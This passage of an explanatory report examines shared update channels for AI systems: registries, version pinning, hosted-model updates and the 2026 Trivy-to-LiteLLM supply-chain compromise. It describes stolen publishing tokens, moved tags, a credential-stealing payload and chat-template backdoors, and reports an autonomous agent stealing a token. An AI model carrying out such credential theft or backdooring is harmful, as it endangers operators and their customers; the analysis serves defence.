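# Shared updates as a common point of failure for AI systems

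## How do updates reach an AI system?

A software update replaces a program, or a file the program needs, with a new version. Developers issue updates to fix bugs, close security holes and add features. In an AI system, updates can change ordinary code and also parts that older software did not have: the model weights (numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers), the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and the filters that screen its output.

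Few organisations that run an AI system write much of it themselves. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites a measurement by the company Synopsys in which open-source components made up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. Most of these components come from a few public stores called registries. Python programmers use PyPI, which lists more than 670,000 packages, and JavaScript programmers use npm, which serves tens of billions of downloads a week. Hugging Face is a model hub, which does the same job for model weights and the files that go with them.

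An update channel is the whole route a new version takes from its maker to the systems that run it. Many systems share the same channels, so one bad version can break or expose many of them at about the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which systems that look independent fail together because they share a component.

A hypothetical retailer runs an assistant for its customers. For difficult questions, the assistant calls a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and is reached over the internet. The calls go through an AI gateway, a program that passes requests to many providers and holds the retailer's keys for them. The retailer uses LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives access to more than 100 models through one interface, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started*. For the simpler job of sorting incoming messages, the retailer downloads the open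 weights of a small model from Hugging Face and runs them on its own machines with vLLM, a program that loads a model and serves requests to it. This set-up is not unusual, and vLLM's documentation page *LiteLLM* gives instructions for running the two programs together.

### From source code to the retailer's machine

Suppose the developers of a gateway fix a bug. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, divides the delivery of that fix into source, build and distribution stages, and gives examples of real attacks on this process.

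A developer writes the change, a second person ideally reviews it, and the project's repository records it. Everyone who later receives the change has to trust the server that hosts the repository and the people who can write to the repository. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with write access added code that redirected funds to the contractor. With PHP, a programming language, an attacker got into the project's own server and inserted two malicious changes.

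Next, a build pipeline turns the source code into a package that a machine can install. The pipeline is a series of automated steps, often run on a hosted service. It fetches other packages as it runs, so their makers also influence the result. Using a hosted service also means trusting its hardware, software and administrators. Attackers who broke into the build platform of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, planted a tool that added malicious behaviour during each build, so a review of the source code could not have found it.

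The project or its build platform may then sign the package so that anyone with the matching public key can check who issued it and whether it has changed since. Users who rely on the signature trust the holder of the private key to keep it safe. Many packages have no signature, or have one that nobody checks. Kalu and Davis cite several studies that found uneven adoption of signing, especially in open-source software.

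The developer or the pipeline then publishes the new version, which requires a publishing credential, the key or token that lets its holder release versions under the project's name. A registry keeps a mapping from names to files. Each file stays fixed, but publishing changes which file the name points to. In SLSA's terms, the real registry is whoever can change what users will accept under that name. If users accept only packages signed with one particular key, the real registry is whoever can use that key.

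An attacker with the right credential can distribute a malicious update without access to the source code or the build. At Codecov, which makes software testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that customers downloaded from directly. Users also have to trust the operators of package registries. In 2013, intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, and its staff had to rebuild the service and verify its packages.

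Many companies download software from a mirror or from a copy on their own server instead of directly from the registry. Kalu and Davis count two parties when the maker hands software straight to the user, three when there is a registry in between, and four when a mirror or cache comes after the registry. A registry's login checks and audit logs cover only what the registry delivers, so companies that use a mirror must also trust its operator.

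Finally, an installer on the retailer's machine looks up the name, fetches the file and installs it and everything it depends on. Most of those dependencies will come from makers the retailer has never heard of. SLSA's example of an attack through a dependency is event-stream, a JavaScript package. The attacker controlled an innocuous dependency of event-stream and published a malicious version of that dependency with no matching change in its source code.

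SLSA recommends trusting a small number of platforms, hardening them, and checking automatically that each package came from one of them. This is sensible, since nobody can vet thousands of individual developers. But more then depends on each platform, and Kalu and Davis describe the central registries as single points of control and potentially of failure.

### Who decides when a version changes

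vLLM's instructions install both vLLM and LiteLLM with one command, and the command contains no version numbers. On a fresh machine it fetches whatever is newest that day. LiteLLM's example for running the gateway as a container (a bundle of a program with everything it needs) uses the tag "latest". Downloads from Hugging Face behave in the same way by default, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains: without further instruction the software takes the latest files from a model's main branch. All of these are floating versions, in which the name stays the same and the thing behind it moves.

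Operators can instead pin a dependency to one exact version so that it does not change by itself. They pin a package by its version number and can pin a model on Hugging Face by its full commit hash, which identifies one particular state of the files. Pinning only the gateway does not pin the libraries it depends on, so an operator who wants the same software every time has to pin those as well.

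A floating version changes a program only at the next installation, not while the program is running. That installation may be only hours away, because automated build systems reinstall software many times a day with no one watching. Kalu and Davis note that machines start a significant share of registry downloads.

These are all pull updates, because the operator's own machine fetches the new version. In a push update, the maker changes what the operator is using without the operator having to do anything. Hosted models are well suited to push updates because the provider runs the computers.

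Some providers nevertheless give customers a choice. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers, offers up to three settings for a standard deployment, described in its *model versions*. The customer can move to each new version when it becomes the default, move only when Microsoft retires the current version, or opt out of automatic upgrades. If the customer opts out, the deployment stops accepting requests and returns errors once Microsoft retires its version.

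Hosted models can also have floating names. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models under that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production use.

### The parts that change separately

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides a language model's supply chain into libraries, datasets, models and applications. A finer division is more useful for describing updates, because a "model" in that sense includes several files that can change independently, and because some of the parts that matter most to a customer stay on the provider's servers.

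**Libraries and serving software.** The gateway, vLLM and the libraries beneath them are ordinary programs. Their maintainers release new versions, and the retailer downloads them. The retailer can decline an update for as long as it likes, because its own copy of the old version keeps working.

Whoever controls an open-weight model's page on Hugging Face can upload a new version, but the retailer doesn't have to take it. With a hosted model, the provider holds the only copy. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model ID will not change and that any new version will get a new ID. The retailer can therefore decline a new model for a time, but the provider may eventually shut the old one down. OpenAI gives notice before it shuts a model down and may in some cases provide dedicated capacity afterwards. On 26 August 2026, it announced that it would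 shut down four transcription models six months later.

**Tokenizer and chat template.** The tokenizer cuts text into the units that a model processes. The chat template is a small program that arranges the messages of a conversation into the format the model saw in training. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes fetching a model's weights and configuration with one call. In GGUF, a popular format for running open models, the weights, tokenizer settings and template are in a single file, so anyone who downloads the weights also downloads a program. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the serving software runs the template before the user's text reaches the model, and whatever the template adds becomes part of the prompt. A new template can therefore change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights. Developers of large models typically release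 full-precision weights and leave conversion to formats like GGUF to others, so users must also trust whoever does the conversion. The retailer can keep the old files, as with the weights. For a hosted model, the provider handles this step and the customer doesn't see it.

The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Anthropic writes the system prompt for its own apps and revises it from time to time, and users get the new text without choosing it. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these revisions do not apply to customers who call the model from their own software. The retailer writes its own system prompt, and nobody else can change it.

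**Safety classifiers** are separate programs, often small models, that check requests or answers for harmful content. According to Anthropic, its classifiers can change while the model ID stays the same, as can other components, such as the router that directs requests and the logic that picks each next word. Anthropic warns that these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Google's Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms that customers can't modify or disable, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. Customers do control a second set of filters, which are off by default according to Google's *Safety settings*. On its own machines, the retailer has only the filters it chooses and installs itself.

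Before the retailer accepts any update, it tests the system on a set of questions and compares the scores. The program that runs these tests, the evaluation harness, is itself a package with maintainers and updates, and the retailer can pin it to a specific version. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists contaminated evaluation scripts among the weak points of the supply chain, along with malicious model files and altered tokenizers.

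For the retailer this comes to seven channels from outside, if all the supporting libraries count as one:

| What changes | Who issues the change | How it arrives | Can the retailer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (LiteLLM) | Its developers, through PyPI | Pull | Yes, by pinning |
| Serving software (vLLM) | Its developers, through PyPI | Pull | Yes, by pinning |
| Supporting libraries | Many separate maintainers, through PyPI | Pull | Yes, if it pins every one |
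| Evaluation harness | Its maintainers, through PyPI | Pull | Yes, by pinning |
| Open weights, tokenizer and template | Owner of the model's page on Hugging Face | Pull | Yes, by keeping the old files |
| Hosted model | The provider | New model ID, or push behind a floating name | Until the provider retires the old one |
| Provider's router, classifiers and sampling | The provider | Push | No |

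Four of the seven channels run through PyPI. Someone who steals one maintainer's credential can reach the retailer through one package, but a failure at PyPI itself would affect all four, including the one that delivers the tools the retailer uses to test the others.

### What can go wrong

A compromised update is one that an attacker has altered or issued. The damage depends on where the update runs. For example, a malicious release of the gateway would run on the machine that holds the keys to every model provider the retailer uses.

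A faulty update contains an unintentional error. Sometimes it causes a regression, where something that worked before the update stops working. It may also carry a latent defect, which appears only later and under particular conditions, so testing on the day of installation does not reveal it. New models can have such faults too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with a bug in how its systems encoded images, which made both models worse at understanding them. It fixed the bug three days later and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the retailer had switched to Sol on the first day to read photographs of damaged goods, it would have received poorer answers for three days, then received the fix without having to install it.

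The remaining failure is that a needed fix never arrives. This gets less attention, perhaps because nothing visibly happens. The maker may have stopped work on the package, or the operator may not know that a fix exists. A fix can also arrive only in part. Natanzi and Tang point out that repairing a language-model system may involve changing its prompts, filters, stored memories, model versions or tool permissions, and these changes do not all arrive through the same channel.

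Pinning makes this last failure more likely, though it protects against the other two. If the image bug had been in vLLM, every operator would have had to learn about the fix and install it, and a retailer with a pinned version would have kept the bug until someone changed the pin.

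## Does a shared update channel raise the total risk or only concentrate it?

The retailer shares PyPI with many other companies, and a failure there would affect all of them at once. Sharing PyPI does not necessarily make failures more frequent or more harmful in total. Part of the answer is arithmetic, and the rest depends on facts about attackers and software that are harder to obtain.

### One channel or ten

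Suppose 1,000 companies each run one AI system, and each update channel has, for illustration, a 1% chance per year of delivering a bad update that breaks every system on it. Suppose also that channels fail independently. If all 1,000 systems share one channel, they all break in one year out of 100 on average, and none break in the other 99. If they are split evenly across ten channels, failures happen in more years, but usually only 100 systems break in each of those years.

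| | 1 channel | 2 channels | 10 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems on each channel | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Expected number of broken systems per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one channel fails | 1% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the number broken | 99 | 70 | 31 |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number broken | 10,000 | 5,050 | 1,090 |

The expected number of broken systems is the same in every column. With N systems, k channels and a failure probability of p per channel, each channel carries N/k systems and adds Np/k to the expected number, for a total of Np. The variance, which measures how much the yearly number varies around that average, is N²p(1−p)/k, so it is a tenth as large with ten channels as with one. The standard deviation falls more slowly because it is the square root of the variance.

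A company that looks only at its own system sees no difference, because it has a 1% chance of trouble either way. The difference matters to anyone who depends on many of these systems at once.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

If the owner of a broken system loses the same amount whether or not other systems break, the expected loss is also the same in every column. A shared channel then concentrates the risk without adding to it.

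The harm from one system's failure often depends on how many others fail at the same time. Suppose one repair crew can restore ten systems a day. If 100 systems fail, the last owner waits ten days, and the owners together lose about 500 days of service. If 1,000 fail, the last owner waits 100 days, and the total loss is about 50,000 days. The total loss grows with the square of the number of systems that fail. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike left technicians repairing Windows computers by hand.

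With harm of this kind, the expected harm is the variance plus the square of the average. That is 990 + 100 = 1,090 for ten channels, compared with 10,000 for a single channel. For the expected harm to be equal, the single channel's yearly chance of failure would have to fall from 1% to about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the chance for each of the ten.

Harm also grows faster than the number of failed systems because fewer substitutes remain. If 100 of 1,000 shops lose their assistants, customers can go to the other 900, but if all 1,000 lose them, customers have nowhere else to go.

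Other failures don't follow this pattern. A provider that holds the only copy of a model can repair it once for everybody, as OpenAI did with its image bug, and the repair takes no longer for 1,000 customers than for 100. In other cases, the first failure does nearly all the damage. If all 1,000 systems hold a copy of the same secret, an attacker needs to get into only one of them. With ten channels instead of one, the attacker has ten ways in, and the yearly chance of a leak rises from 1% to 9.6%.

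### Substitutes and requirements

The companies in the example each needed one channel. Most real systems need several at once, so adding channels has the opposite effect and raises the risk of failure. A system that needs all of 30 independent channels, each with a 1% chance of failure, works only if none fails. The probability of that is 0.99^30, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one fails. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the retailer's seven channels fails would be 6.8%.

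A shared channel lowers the risk for a system that fails when any one of its components gets a bad update. If 30 components each use a separate channel, and each channel fails independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 26%. If all 30 use one channel with the same failure rate, the chance is 1%. An operator therefore has good reason to get every component through one channel, even when everyone else would be better off if operators used different ones.

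A second channel lowers the risk if it can replace the first and whatever switches between them is reliable enough. If the retailer could use either of two hosted models, and each failed independently 1% of the time, both would be down together only 0.01% of the time. But if the gateway that switched between them also failed 1% of the time, the retailer would be without a model about 1.01% of the time, slightly more than with one model and no gateway.

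### The monoculture debate

Security experts argued over most of this twenty years ago, when the shared component was Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited Windows' share of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002 as 94%, and called this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. The trade association that published the paper had already warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case, though both it and the seven experts who wrote the paper said they had reached their conclusions independently.

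Geer and colleagues' central argument distinguishes redundancy from diversity. Spare computers protect against random faults, because a second machine can take over when the first one breaks, but they don't protect against an attack that works on every machine with the same flaw. The worms Nimda and Slammer had spread fast because the next computer they reached was very likely running the software they exploited. Only a mixture of systems limits that kind of damage, so Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, a rule they wrote "would moot monoculture risk".

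It would do much less than that on the figures in the table. A 50% cap corresponds to two channels, where a single failure still breaks 500 systems and squared harm falls only by half. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, came round to a similar view, writing in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that "two is little better than one" and pointing out that potato farmers in South America grow hundreds of varieties. Bradner (2004) had made the practical version of this objection a few months after the original report. Ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about 10% of an organisation's machines exposed to any one flaw, but Bradner doubted that anyone could find more than three real candidates.

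Schneier also argued that diversity takes money and expertise, and that a network of mixed systems is open to attacks on any one of them. He added that computers running the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and patches, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. This last point applies less to updates, because a worm has to break into each machine, whereas machines fetch updates themselves and operators configure their firewalls to let them in. The remaining differences are mostly in timing, since some operators install updates late and others pin a version.

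The US Air Force met the problem in practice when it decided to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the plan in October 2007. Its report, by Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, makes the answer depend on the kind of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit a machine that someone has set up badly. A monoculture helps, because experts can work out one good configuration and copy it everywhere.
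- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Here a monoculture does harm, since all the machines have the same flaws.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that its neighbours place in it. Diversity makes these easier, because a weakness in any kind of machine gives the attacker a way in.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add automated diversity, tools that randomly rearrange each copy of a program in memory so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended the same combination. The advice assumes that bad configuration is the main problem, and the workshop had no data to check this. Automated diversity also works only some of the time, and it often turns a break-in into a crash.

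Randomizing where a program sits in memory would do little against a bad update. Malicious code in a compromised update arrives as part of the program, so it runs wherever the program is loaded. The same is true of an ordinary programming error. The argument about configuration does apply to update channels, where it becomes the claim that experts can run one channel better than many people with less time and skill can run their own.

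### Do separate channels fail separately?

The arithmetic so far has assumed that channels fail independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of each channel's failures come from a cause that all ten share, such as a library they all use. Each channel still fails 1% of the time, but in one year out of 500 all ten fail together, and the expected squared harm rises from 1,090 to about 2,860. A single channel would then need to be only three and a half times safer to match them, instead of nine times.

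This kind of common-cause failure also affects hardware. An aircraft crashed because a vibration struck all three parts of a system that its designers had triplicated for safety. Knight and Leveson give this example in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which remains the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently.

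Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

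Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university does not explain the shared faults.

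Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also noted that redundancy can reduce reliability by adding components, as the gateway does in the retailer's case. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment does have clear limits, since it used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers.

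In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 of them passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three deciding by majority failed 131 times. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. If failures had been fully independent, though, the average group would have failed less than once.

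The choice of model seems to matter most for whether failures are independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference.

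These experiments tested programs, not the channels that deliver them, so their numbers do not apply directly to channels. They do give a reason to doubt that separate channels fail independently. Two gateways from unrelated teams may use the same library, come from the same registry and contain code written by the same model. Evaluators who share test tools have the same problem. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare. Major channels fail rarely enough for this to be a practical problem.

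### Better defended or more often attacked?

A big channel can be safer than a small one because more people and money go into protecting it. Schneier argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. The same should hold for registries, since few companies could run a private one as carefully as a full-time security team runs a shared one.

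A big channel, however, gives attackers more to gain. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) describes a "monoculture penalty" with two causes: common products attract more attackers, and infections spread faster among them. Faster spread matters mainly for worms, but the attraction to attackers applies directly to update channels. The attacks on LiteLLM fit this pattern, since a popular gateway holds many companies' keys. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, wrote that farmers have to put ever more energy and fertiliser into a monoculture, which suggests that guarding a single channel may take ever more effort.

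Suppose ten small channels each serve 100 systems and face one serious attack a year, which has a 1% chance of success. Suppose also that a single channel serving all 1,000 systems would face ten such attacks a year. With equally good defences, the large channel would fail in 9.6% of years, so sharing would raise the expected number of broken systems from 10 a year to 96. To bring that average back to 10, each attack on the large channel would have to be ten times less likely to succeed. If harm grows with the square of the number of systems broken, each attack would have to be about ninety times less likely to succeed to match the small channels, which would be hard even for a good security team to achieve.

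Attackers may not behave like this, and some will prefer a small channel that nobody watches. The case for large channels is also stronger for accidental failures, because size does not cause more programming errors and many users will report a fault sooner than a few. Neither Geer and colleagues nor Schneier measured how often large and small channels fail. The Air Force workshop found no principled way to weigh such trade-offs, and the claim that larger channels are safer overall is still a judgement.

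### How concentrated AI distribution is

Real channels differ in size, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can account for. Economists use it to measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal suppliers score 0.1. With unequal channels, the variance is N²p(1−p) times this index. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal channels that would have the same variance.

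Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that concentration fell after 2022, when thousands of hobbyists and small groups began publishing models, and rose again in 2025. In their data for models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, and DeepSeek had 9.6%. The shares of the top ten publishers imply an index of about 0.05, equivalent to roughly 20 channels of equal size.

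That figure describes the danger from one publisher's stolen credential. All of these publishers distribute through Hugging Face, so the index is 1 for a failure of the hub itself. The largest publisher did not train most of the models it distributes. Together, lmstudio-community and two similar groups, which convert other developers' models into more convenient formats, account for over 22% of recent downloads.

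Downloads of individual models are uneven as well. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for only 200 models, apparently because the researchers built their sample from the top 200 of each week. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article from October 2025, counted 45.4 billion downloads and found that 50 companies, groups and individuals accounted for 80% of them. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that in July 2026, ten models accounted for 24.8% of downloads among the 3,000 most popular.

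Download counts are a rough guide to how many systems one bad update would reach. Automated processes fetch the same files repeatedly, so Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day for each model, which reduced the total to 2.2 billion downloads. This count better reflects how many people use a model, but the repeated automatic downloads also matter for update risk, because a machine that fetches the newest files every day will pick up a bad version quickly.

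Some popular channels may have no one maintaining them. Sixteen of the 50 most downloaded publishers were individuals, and only six of those had published a new model in 2025. An inactive owner may not notice for some time that their account has been stolen.

Software packages show a similar split. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, a 2025 survey of 52 language-model projects, found that 60.1% of the packages appeared only once, while 11% appeared more than ten times. An attacker who wants to reach many projects would choose from the 11%, though the packages that appear once may get less scrutiny.

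Models also share ancestors. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* reports that 42.8% of models rely on other models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A derivative with its own copy of the weights does not change when Alibaba uploads a new version, so Qwen is not an update channel for it. But the copy includes any latent defect already in the weights, so the same defect can appear in thousands of models under different names.

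Hub download counts leave out hosted models, where a single pushed update can reach every customer. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

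## How does an attacker take over an update channel?

An attacker who controls one step of an update channel can reach every user further along it, because the users' machines fetch the new version themselves. For example, an attacker who takes over a popular package can reach the people who already use it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), malware on PyPI usually arrives instead as a new package, often with a name close to that of a popular one, and the attacker has to hope that people install it.

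### Points of entry

An attacker can take over an update channel most directly through a maintainer's account. In March 2026, North Korean attackers tricked their way into the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million downloads a week, and published versions that pulled in a malicious dependency. These versions stayed on npm for less than three hours. Vanderlee and Carrera, who work at Google, write in *Batten Down Your Packages* (2026) that the company still helped affected customers in at least 13 countries. Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required a second proof of identity from anyone who publishes packages. This makes a stolen password much less useful, although attackers can also trick people into giving up some kinds of second proof.

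An automated build pipeline can't enter a code from someone's phone, so it often uses a stored publishing credential. On PyPI, this has traditionally been a token that stays valid until somebody cancels it. A thief who copies the token can use it long after the break-in if the owner doesn't notice the theft.

An attacker can also get in through the build pipeline. The best-known example is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which Vanderlee and Carrera attribute to a Russian espionage group. The attackers planted a tool on the build platform that altered the software during each build, and customers received the result as an ordinary update from a supplier they trusted. Signing doesn't help much here, because a signature made after the build also covers the malicious code. An attack like this takes more planning than stealing a token, but it can stay hidden for longer.

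Pipelines also run tools that other people wrote, such as test programs and security scanners. Each tool has its own update channel and often runs with access to the pipeline's secrets. If an attacker takes over a tool's channel, every project that runs the tool may leak its publishing credential to the attacker, who can then take over those projects' channels too. A criminal group called TeamPCP did this in March 2026.

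### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known security holes. Thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines, according to Trend Micro. In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a token with broad privileges. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this first theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw rather than to TeamPCP. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) makes the weaker claim that there is no proof TeamPCP had chosen Trivy as a target from the outset.

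On 1 March, Aqua disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials. The work took a few days, and Aqua didn't cancel all the old credentials at once. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua said the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets as Aqua issued them.

The attackers used their remaining access on 19 March. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how they published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and altered versions that people were already using. Many pipelines call Trivy through a small component on GitHub and choose its version by a tag, a label that the owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the component's 77 tags. A pipeline that had used one of those tags for years would run the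 attackers' code the next time it started. Pipelines would have been protected if they had pinned the component to a full commit hash instead of a tag.

The malicious component collected secrets first and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua identified the attack after about three hours, though it advises anyone who used the component up to 05:40 UTC the next morning to assume their secrets were compromised. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions as container images. Aqua has found no sign that they reached its paid product, which has a separate build system and takes in changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review.

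LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline to check LiteLLM for security problems. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machine they were installed on. Datadog Security Labs stresses that this was the real LiteLLM package, not an imitation, so anyone who asked for the newest version got the malicious one.

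The two versions differed in when the malicious code ran. In 1.82.7, it was inside the gateway program and ran only if Python loaded that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code could run even when no program was using LiteLLM. This version also had a bug. The file started a second copy of Python, which processed the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of resources. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after this crashed his computer. LiteLLM had come with a plugin for his code editor, and he hadn't chosen to install it. SOCRadar thinks the theft would have continued considerably longer without the bug. This seems likely, since the rest of the malware ran quietly.

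How the attackers got from Trivy to PyPI is less certain than some accounts suggest. CloudSEK (2026) says LiteLLM's own build produced and published the malicious releases. LiteLLM's developers write in their *Security Update* (2026) that the attackers bypassed the build and uploaded the packages directly, and that they found no malicious code in the main branch of their repository. PyPI's account, that the compromised scanner exposed a token, fits the developers' version better. But CloudSEK notes in a later timeline that nobody has published the pipeline job, the token or the login record that would settle the matter.

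### What LiteLLM's developers did wrong

In *Security Townhall Updates*, written three days after the attack, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give three contributing causes. Dholakia is LiteLLM's chief executive and Jaff is its chief technology officer, so this is the project's own account.

- All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment. The scanner could therefore see secrets that only the publishing step needed.
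- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two stores of container images were permanent, and the pipeline kept them in environment variables, which any program running there can read.
- The pipeline didn't pin Trivy, so it picked up the malicious version without anyone deciding to upgrade.

Removing any one of these would probably have stopped this attack, or at least made it harder. If the scanner had been pinned to a reference the attackers couldn't move, it would have stayed on a clean version. A scanner running in its own environment could have been compromised without exposing the publishing credential. If the pipeline had requested a short-lived credential only when publishing, there would have been no permanent token to steal.

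The last of the three complicates the usual advice to keep security tools up to date. A scanner needs recent information about security holes, but LiteLLM's pipeline also fetched a new copy of the scanner program itself and gave it access to everything. The developers have since begun to separate testing, scanning and publishing, and to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones.

### Why attack an AI gateway?

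An attacker who gets into the retailer's gateway obtains its keys for every model provider without breaking into any of the providers. Sonatype, a software security company quoted by Help Net Security, says this made LiteLLM a valuable target, and adds that such a package can often read other sensitive settings.

Stolen model keys are easy to turn into money. Business Standard (2026) reports findings by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on "token jacking", in which thieves resell access to AI models through intermediaries at a steep discount while the key's owner pays the bill. Some companies ran up millions of dollars in charges before they noticed. Developers' accounts are especially attractive to thieves because companies often give them high spending limits to encourage experiments.

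Several popular frameworks for building AI agents, including CrewAI and DSPy, install LiteLLM as a dependency, so it also ends up on machines whose owners have never heard of it. If the retailer had removed its gateway but kept one of these frameworks unpinned, a fresh installation on the morning of 24 March could still have fetched the malicious release.

The attack didn't affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container that includes the gateway. The developers build the image from a list of exact versions, and it didn't use the malicious PyPI packages. People who built their own image that day without pinning LiteLLM to an exact version didn't have this protection. The attack also didn't affect LiteLLM's hosted service or installations made directly from its source code.

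This was partly luck, because the credentials for publishing LiteLLM's container images were in the same environment as the PyPI token. CloudSEK's timeline lists them as exposed, though CloudSEK found no evidence that anyone misused them. The attackers did use stolen credentials to publish malicious Trivy images. If they had done the same to LiteLLM, pinning exact versions inside the genuine image would not have protected operators who fetched whatever image was tagged "latest".

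### Forty minutes or three hours?

LiteLLM's developers said the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and most later reports repeat this. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) instead reports that PyPI quarantined the package at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. Quarantine stops installers from fetching a package while the registry's staff examine it. PyPI itself says the packages were live for 2 hours and 32 minutes.

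These figures can't all be right, because PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, about twice as long as the packages were supposedly available.

Download counts offer a rough check on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of them. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate, which is plausible if the rest of the installations were pinned to older versions. Over 40 minutes, they would come to almost 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives an early count of just over 40,000, which would fit the shorter period. PyPI's figures are the better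 ones to use because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published its figures later. LiteLLM's developers advise checking every installation made up to 16:00 UTC that day.

### Downloads, files and victims

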